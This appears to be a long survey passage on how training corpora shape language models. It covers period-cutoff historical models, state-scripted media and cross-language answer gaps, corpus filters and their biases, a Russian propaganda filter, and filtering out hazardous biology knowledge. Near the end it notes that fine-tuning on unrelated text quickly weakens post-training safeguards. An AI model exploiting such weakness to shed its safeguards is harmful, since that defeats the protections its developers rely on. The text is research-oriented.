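Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne trained the Ranke-4B family of models on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Comparing two of these models could isolate the effect of the cutoff date better than comparing Talkie with its twin, provided the kinds of sources and the quality of the scans stay similar.

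Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a smaller model, TimeCapsule, on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, over a third of them parliamentary or legal. They argue in *TIMECAPSULE* that the model's mistakes about modern things can reveal how Victorians connected ideas. In their main example, it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which they link to associations between calculation and vitality in the corpus.

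That reading is hard to test. Small models write nonsense about many subjects, and a model that can describe only 0.5 percent of historical events from its own period will often produce strange phrases for no historical reason. A fair test would give the same prompts to an equally small model trained on other text, then ask readers who don't know which model wrote which output to identify the Victorian associations. Even experts might struggle. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed excerpts to two humanities scholars, each mistook about 40 percent of the genuine Victorian ones for machine-written text.

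### Can such a model be a historical source?

A model with a cutoff can help historians avoid hindsight. A historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget that war followed, and a model trained on modern text has the same problem. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight from a model. Telling the model to answer as if it were 1938 changes the style of the answer, but text about later events still affects the weights.

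A model trained on period text can predict such text better than a much larger modern model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) compared models trained on Polish text from before 1918 with modern Polish models, using period text that neither group was meant to have trained on. The smallest historical model, with 47 million parameters, averaged 1.333 bits per byte (lower is better). Bielik, a modern model about thirty times larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 1.573.

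Historians need a model to do more than predict the words of a period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each of its 866 questions specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a history by an Indian nationalist in 1922. Depending on the question, the model has to restore missing text, write a passage or line of dialogue that suits the context, supply facts, or draw conclusions.

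They scored the answers in two ways. The likelihood score measures how often a model gives a real period answer a higher probability than the wrong answers offered with it. In the free-writing test, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model compares it with authentic and inauthentic ones. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

| Model | Method | Missing text | Period writing | Knowledge and inference |
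|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's web-trained twin, base | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie, chat version | Free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of what Talkie's corpus adds. Part of its lead comes from style, because many of the wrong answers are in modern prose, to which a web-trained model assigns a higher probability. Underwood and colleagues also found that further training on period text raised the score of a small modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 8.6 to 36.2 on missing text, close to Talkie's score. But Qwen still has its modern knowledge, so the further training doesn't solve the problem of hindsight.

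Even though GPT-6 Astra's training included the modern web, it did far better than Talkie in free writing. It was also better at matching the style of a particular date, with an average error of 4 years compared with Talkie's 12.6. But like other recent commercial models, it tended to exaggerate whatever now seems old-fashioned. These models may, for example, add "thee" and "thou" where no writer of the time would have used them, or make female characters too pious. A student who wants a plausible Victorian voice may do better with the modern model, as long as someone points out the exaggerations.

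The likelihood test matters more for research. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 book on manners and checking how its probability changes with the date, country or type of publication in the prompt. Counting phrases works poorly here because the exact sentence may appear only once in the archive. A well-calibrated model could estimate how likely similar statements were in each setting, and historians could then look for documents that support or contradict the pattern. None of the models they tested is accurate enough yet to be a firm basis for such work.

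A more ambitious proposal is to use these models in psychology experiments as substitutes for people who have died. Varnum and colleagues put forward the idea in 2024, and *LLMs4All* (2025) summarises it. Researchers would train a model on a society's letters, fiction and scholarly works, then ask it the questions a psychologist would ask living participants. The model can respond to new questions, which letters and diaries can't, and its answers might reveal more about how people thought than counts of particular words can.

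A fluent reply to a new question still needs checking. Researchers who simulate living respondents can compare the results with real surveys, but nobody can survey the people of 1850. The surviving texts that could be used as a check are often the same kind that trained the model. Asking Talkie a question 1,000 times also wouldn't be equivalent to asking 1,000 participants, because it would only give a precise estimate of how one model tends to answer.

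The people in the archive are also a poor sample of the population. In TimeCapsule's corpus, masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones five to one, although men and women were about equally numerous. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about their age, profession and home, the answers described mostly men, often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Many people are missing because they could not write, they never published, or no library kept their papers.

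*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) uses Talkie to study how living people respond to it, a question it is better suited to. The researchers had 240 participants talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict that model's moral judgments. People tend to believe that past societies were more moral than their own, and this belief weakened more among those who had talked to Talkie. The researchers say that such an experiment doesn't establish what people believed in 1930, and that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff. Talkie's twin would be a closer match than GPT-5.5, but at the end of May 2026 the project's Hugging Face page, talkie, offered the twin only as a base model, without a chat version.

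The same page listed no public dataset, which is one of historians' main objections. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) criticise the developers for using text that was easy to obtain and for presenting the result to the public as "an LM from 1930". In one exchange they reproduce, Talkie generated a reply saying it would not let a Black professor teach its child. A casual user could take this as the general view in 1930, although many people then, including Black parents and teachers, would have rejected it. The developers later added a filter that hides such answers behind a warning that users can click past.

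Grigorian and Yaghoobian defend leaving prejudice in the output, arguing that a model trained to avoid racist text would be useless for studying the history of racism. That is a good reason not to clean up a research model, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about Talkie's corpus. Without the corpus, a historian cannot check whether an answer reflects hundreds of newspapers or a few books, or who wrote them.

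Covering ordinary people better would require different sources. Polay and colleagues point out that much of what people wrote was never printed, and that most digitised handwriting has not been transcribed. Breen suggests post-training a model on the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which preserve the speech of defendants and witnesses as well as lawyers. TypewriterLM's corpus includes some of these records, but they make up only 0.07 percent of its tokens.

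## State-controlled news and what models say in different languages

Library catalogues and copyright law largely determined what text was available to train Talkie. In many countries, the government has a similar influence over the political text available to train today's models. It can make newspapers print its scripts and stop them from printing criticism. In the earlier formula, censorship lowers r for other versions of events, which adds to the effect of the scripts.

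*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China, that trace this influence from web pages to chatbots' answers. The paper uses "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a government has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it, so an official script copied by a commercial newspaper counts. Its examples come from 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed scripts from the central authorities, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

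### Official text in a Chinese web corpus

In the first study, the researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl that includes 189 million Chinese documents. They listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and compared the lists using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers of times that run i occurs in the two documents. If each document has 100 different runs and they share 20, the score is 20/100 = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6 percent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that 94.8 percent involved such copying.

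About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's web address by 41 to 1. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because deduplication can delete a Wikipedia page and keep another site's copy of it. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text instead of its address, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

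Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every such site on the researchers' lists would leave most of this text in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages share only a passage with an official article. Some come from outlets that must carry the scripts, but the researchers think more result from official wording spreading across the Chinese internet. A match also doesn't show that a page supports the government, since a critic's page that quotes an official announcement at length would match too.

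### Phrases that models complete from memory

In the second study, the researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training data is not public, for memorisation, the ability to reproduce training text nearly word for word. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many that were typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40 percent of the length of the longer of the two.

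The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. One memorised phrase describes someone who kept breaking party discipline even after the 18th Party Congress.

A model might guess the end of a cliché without ever having read it. To check this, the researchers measured how predictable each opening was in a sample of CulturaX, using its entropy:

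$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of cases in which the opening leads to continuation i, so H is zero when only one continuation occurs. H was zero for 44 percent of the ordinary openings but only 6.47 percent of the state-coordinated ones. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes it more likely that the models had trained on them. The test can't identify the page a model learned a phrase from, because many sites repeat the same wording.

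### Extra training on official news

A model can memorise official phrases without giving more favourable answers about the government. The cleanest test of whether official text makes answers more favourable would be to train large models from scratch with and without it, but this costs too much. In the third study, the researchers instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They made three versions, each trained further on a different set of Chinese documents, and compared them with the original.

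| Extra training text | What it has in common with the scripted articles | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Random web text with little official wording | Length | Yes, under the Communist Party's leadership |
| Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers | Topic, year and length | No, its system is a hybrid |
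| Scripted articles | | No, it is a democracy |

The random web text shows the effect of training on more Chinese text of any kind. The unscripted articles show the effect of Chinese news about similar subjects from the same years, so any further change is probably due to the scripts.

The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the new or the original model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect.

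The 80 percent figure measures only how often the answers became more favourable, so a model whose answers were all very slightly more favourable could score just as high. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and the scripted articles again had the largest effect.

One of the paper's referees objected that commercial corpora mix official text with neutral and critical text, whereas this small model was trained on concentrated official text near the end of its training. Waight and colleagues replied that they had also tested unscripted news and ordinary web text, and that the English fine-tuning came after the Chinese documents. But they agree that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, so the effect in commercial models could be smaller. The extra documents also had less effect when the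 researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. The main results held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, which matches how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

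### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. The researchers then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

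The researchers then used language models to judge answers from more chatbots. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company.

Researchers who write their own questions may choose ones that ordinary users would never ask, so for the fifth study the team collected 822 real prompts from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

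The researchers estimate that only about 1.7 percent of WildChat's Chinese conversations begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. About 30 percent of these prompts ask for information or an opinion, and about half ask for a piece of writing, such as a school essay. Slanted wording in that writing could also reach people who read it without using the chatbot.

The slant of an answer depends on the model as well as the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered 99 percent of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in both languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and also found differences between the models and between the languages.

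### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should have one too. In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. This excluded languages such as Spanish, in which many governments and independent newspapers contribute text. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, its leaders and its institutions, in both the national language and English.

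The lower a country's press freedom score, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while those of the GPT models tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language.

The pattern mostly remained when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, which suggests that unusually hostile English text about repressive countries isn't the only cause. It generally disappeared when they asked about the United States, so models don't simply give warmer answers about every country in these languages. China was a partial exception, since models answered somewhat more favourably about it in the languages of less free countries.

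The evidence from the most repressive countries is limited. Only ten of the 37 countries, including India, Turkey, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, fall into the two lowest categories of the World Press Freedom Index. The index also covers journalists' safety and economic conditions, so it is a rough measure of state control. Other measures, including how often governments censor political information online, gave similar results.

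### Ordinary text as a rival explanation

People may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. Chinese-language text would then be more favourable to China even if the government had never scripted an article.

The experiment with Llama suggests this is partly right, because random Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favourable. The original model's answer described China's local elections as fair "to a certain extent". After training on random web text, its answer described them as fair and just, and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system. But scripted articles had a larger effect than either random text or unscripted news on similar topics, so ordinary Chinese text doesn't explain the whole change.

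National pride also doesn't easily explain why several commercial models gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. It explains the differences between countries even less well. If pride were enough, answers about Denmark should be more favourable in Danish than in English, but the researchers found no such general tendency in free countries like Denmark.

In a smaller study, researchers asked models in 56 languages at what age a child should receive particular vaccine doses in 59 countries. The most common answer in any language was the American schedule. For doses on which a country's schedule differs from the American one, GPT-4o gave the right local age about 8 percent of the time when 60 percent of the language's speakers lived in that country, and 16.8 percent of the time when 98 percent did. So official text can influence a model's answers in a language even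 when it isn't propaganda, especially when one country produces most of the writing in that language.

Official text is still hard to separate from ordinary text. Censors delete critical posts, and people who fear punishment don't write them, so even the random web pages in the Llama experiment partly reflect state control. Some people in repressive countries also sincerely support their governments. And these countries differ from freer ones in other ways, such as how much text their languages have online. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that state control best explains the six studies taken together. The studies make a strong case that official text affects answers, but they don't establish how much of the gap between languages it causes.

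The gap also doesn't show that any government was trying to influence chatbots. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the team writes that it has no evidence of deliberate attempts in the past but expects governments to try. The scripts in the Chinese studies were written for people, mostly before chatbots became popular. Covert networks of websites, such as the Pravda network, are a separate case.

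### Newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the paper appeared, the companies had largely retired the models it tested. So Waight and colleagues repeated the main tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published the results on a companion website. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released even newer models.

Across 38 countries, the original 37 plus China, the correlation between press freedom and more favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. In a simple linear model, differences in press freedom therefore account for about 79 percent of the variation between countries. This relationship is between national averages, and answers to single questions vary much more.

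All nine models in the *Model Audit* gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answers were more favourable in 59 percent of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a Chinese government slogan. A small gap between languages therefore doesn't prove that a model is neutral. A company could even remove the gap by secretly translating every question into English, while leaving official text in the model's training data.

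The newer figures are not directly comparable with the original ones because they leave out refusals. In the first version, refusals were judged like any other answer and usually lost. The change matters because some models refuse often. According to the *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions about the 37 countries, and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent.

Newer models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Larger models generally memorise more, but changes in the test may explain part of the increase. The newer models received an explicit instruction to continue the text and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. A match anywhere in the reply counted, so longer replies had more chances to match.

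Chatbots can also refuse requests to criticize governments, and these refusals may have little to do with the amount of official text in their training. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test of ten models by Meta's independent Oversight Board. The board used the same wording to request criticism of political leaders in five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer ones.

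Models differed widely in what they refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. This suggests the refusals came mainly from how companies train models to handle legal risks.

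### What happens when independent publishers leave

Governments also gain a larger share of the news in a corpus when other publishers withdraw. Li, Haider and colleagues measured this using 118 million state media articles covering 136 countries, taken from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and used the State Media Monitor database to separate them from outlets under government editorial control.

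Controlled outlets' share of state media pages in the English corpus rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. It first jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled. A second jump began in late 2024, when the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers blocking crawlers. Measured as shares of all pages, controlled and independent state media changed differently over time.

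| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets thus supplied only a slightly larger share of English web pages in 2025 than in 2013, while the share from independent public media fell almost to zero. In the earlier formula, k fell for independent public media and stayed much the same for controlled outlets. Publishers that want to protect their work from AI companies have good reason to block crawlers, but blocking them leaves models with fewer independent accounts of the news. Corpora that combine many years of crawls still contain the older pages, so the loss should matter most for recent events.

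State media never made up more than about 0.6 percent of the English pages, so the 93 percent is a large share of a very small part of the corpus. The collection also excludes private newspapers and broadcasters, so the figure is not a share of all news. State outlets may still influence answers out of proportion to their page count, since they usually have no paywall and readers often treat them as authoritative.

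The figures also depend on which outlets count as controlled. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled in their main results. Under these labels, the United States has about 9.2 million controlled pages in the English corpus, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent, so the upward trend doesn't depend on the American change, although the exact level does. The label describes who has power over an outlet and doesn't measure its accuracy. Qatar's Al Jazeera also counts as controlled.

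State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

About one Uyghur page in ten therefore comes from a controlled outlet. In Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk, all the state media pages come from independent public broadcasters, which supply text in languages that commercial publishers may neglect. A developer who removed all state media would lose this text too.

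Li and colleagues counted pages on state media outlets' own sites, which made up 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues looked for official wording on any site and found it in 1.64 percent of Chinese documents. Known government and news sites supplied 12 percent of those matches, which is also about 0.2 percent of the Chinese documents. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two teams used different corpora and lists of sites. But it suggests that counting websites could miss most of the official text in other languages as well.

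### State media in search results

Chatbots that search the web can also draw on state media when they answer a question. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. The chatbots did worse in Mandarin than in English. NewsGuard attributes this to the chatbots' sources, since state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin-language websites.

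English searches can also return one government's version of events much more often than another's. The part of Li and colleagues' collection used to study the war in Ukraine had 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. A Russian outlet could write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it. The imbalance was much smaller in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones. A search limited to English-language state media would therefore find mostly Russian accounts, although ordinary search engines also return private news.

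To test how much such articles affect models' answers, the researchers asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. They gave the models either no extra text, Wikipedia articles or articles from state media.

Answers differed most between languages when a model received only articles that a claimant country had published in English for foreign readers. These articles may argue the country's case more forcefully than those for domestic readers, or the models may give more weight to English text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The models were fairly old, and GPT-4o was the strongest, so newer ones may respond differently.

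Each of the four models gave more similar answers across languages when given articles from every claimant at once. But these answers agreed least often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard for factual accuracy. Wikipedia is a reasonable standard for who controls a territory, but less so for who should control it. A chatbot given state media from both sides may therefore become more consistent across languages without becoming more accurate.

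## What corpus builders keep and what they remove

Governments and publishers influence which pages exist and which a crawler can reach. Corpus builders then decide which of those pages to drop, usually by running automatic rules over billions of documents that nobody will read. These rules often make k in the earlier formula lower for some people's writing than for others'.

### Word lists and quality scores

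C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive, is an early and well-documented example of a filtered corpus. Its builders deleted every document that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the list.

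The list removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic, and only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

They also estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model built from tweets and US census data. The list removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. A model built from tweets classifies web pages only roughly, but the differences are large.

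Even so, the list explains only a small part of why African American English is so rare in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07 percent of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11 percent before the list was applied. The rest of the shortage came from who publishes on the web, which pages Common Crawl collected, and C4's other filters, including a strict test for English.

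Among the identities the researchers checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a document removed. In a small sample, they judged 22 percent of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

Unlike a word list, a trained quality filter has to be tested to find out which text it scores highly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. The filter gives a page a high score if the page resembles Wikipedia, books or articles popular on Reddit more than it resembles a random web page. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and compared the scores with data on each school and its area.

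Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Newspapers in areas where homes were worth twice as much scored about one percentage point higher on average, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The comparison between schools did not hold subject constant, so part of the gap may reflect what students in different places write about.

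The scores had little to do with accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that every corpus inevitably reflects some "language ideology", a set of assumptions about whose language is good. Builders can choose and document these assumptions.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters those reports describe. Filters that reduced harmful text also made vulnerable groups less visible in the corpus. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that recent open corpora still often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

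The choice of filter greatly affects which text is flagged. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl and studied those flagged by at least one. Among these, the word list used for C4 flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the trained classifier used for Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, flagged 8.1 percent of the same sentences.

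Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for the web as a whole.

### The political lean of open corpora

Nobody designed these filters to select for political views, but the resulting corpora can still lean one way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political leaning of six English datasets used to train three open models. The study used between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics.

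Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them settled disagreements. "Neutral" covered both centrist documents and those with no political content. In a test on news articles that people had already labelled, this method identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. It may therefore undercount left-leaning text.

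The researchers then used another model to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}.$$

For example, 80 documents in favour and 20 against give a stance of 0.6. To get comparable scores for the models, the researchers asked them about 239 statements from European voting advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each with varied wording. The last column below shows how strongly each model's stances on the eight policies correlate with those in its training data.

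| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example dialogues | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
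| Pairs of replies | Preference optimisation, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

All six datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The post-training data is less political but more one-sided. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, so its lean didn't begin in post-training. Only Olmo 3 had data available for every stage, so the same may not be true of other models.

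The correlations are high, except for Pythia's, which is not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers. But they don't show that each model reflects its own corpus in particular, because the stances of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own. Correlation also ignores scale, so it could be perfect even if a corpus leaned slightly in favour of a policy and the model's answers favoured it strongly.

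Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish cause. Experiments that change the training text provide better causal evidence. In one, Waight, Yang and colleagues trained Llama further on Chinese news.

Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would not necessarily make a corpus neutral. Nobody has established what the ratio should be in a fair corpus, and the two groups often cover different subjects. Renewable energy and minority rights were common in the left-leaning documents, while taxation and gun laws were common in the right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues argue for documenting the mix rather than balancing it.

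The results also suggest that ordinary curation has little effect on a corpus's political direction. The Pile and RefinedWeb are less heavily curated than Dolma 3, but all three lean the same way on all eight policies. They differ mainly in how strong the lean is on some policies, especially economic and foreign policy.

### A filter against propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters from the Latvian company Tilde. Its builders trained it on 2 trillion tokens, mostly in 34 European languages, including 77.5 billion in Russian. They set out to change the political content of this corpus by filtering it for Russian state propaganda. To their knowledge, nobody had previously filtered a model's training text this way.

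The corpus builders first blocked websites in every language, using public lists and their own. The lists covered outlets under European Union sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The builders then filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. They used a statistical method to sort the documents into 200 clusters by which words tend to occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

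Bergmanis and colleagues regard compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. They added the topic filter because they still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda after blocking the listed sites. Their finding is plausible, since most of the official Chinese wording that Waight and colleagues found was outside known government and news sites.

Most Russian-language pages come from Russia, where people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison since March 2022. A law from December 2022 also widened the ban on "LGBT propaganda". The builders' main argument is that these laws suppress other views, so the pages mostly repeat the official view on these subjects, and a model trained on them would learn it as if it were a general consensus.

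The topic filter, however, removes whole subjects, whatever opinions the texts express. An exile's essay against the war or a support forum for gay Russians could fall into the same cluster as a government script and be removed with it. The builders acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. When someone asks TildeOpen in Russian about the war, it relies more on what it learned from other languages, so the filter partly replaces Russian writers' accounts with those of people elsewhere.

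Gururangan and colleagues' argument applies whether corpus builders delete the text or keep it. Deleting it imposes the builders' judgment about which subjects are too contaminated to use, and keeping it accepts the Russian state's selection. The stronger objection is that the rule is crude and applies to only one language. Bergmanis and colleagues justify singling out that language by arguing that people who write in the corpus's other languages can express a range of views. But one of those languages is Turkish, and Turkey was among the countries with the least press freedom in Waight and colleagues' study.

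Nobody knows how much the filter changed the model's answers. The builders did not train a comparison model, which would have been expensive. They also did not test for political bias, because most of their languages have no suitable tests. A cheaper experiment would be to continue training copies of a smaller model, some with the deleted documents and some without, and compare their answers in Russian.

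### Removing hazardous knowledge

Such comparisons do exist for hazardous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without documents on areas of biology that someone could misuse. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens.

The stricter of the two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, the milder filter added a trained classifier, which kept many documents that the list alone would have removed. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filters must have removed harmless biology text too.

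The researchers measured the effect of the filtering with a public test of related but harmless biological knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when the question did not list the possible answers. The researchers found no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and language outside biology.

The gap was also hard to fill with later training. When the researchers trained the models further on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier post-training safeguards. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the original training text, which the researchers agree is not a large amount.

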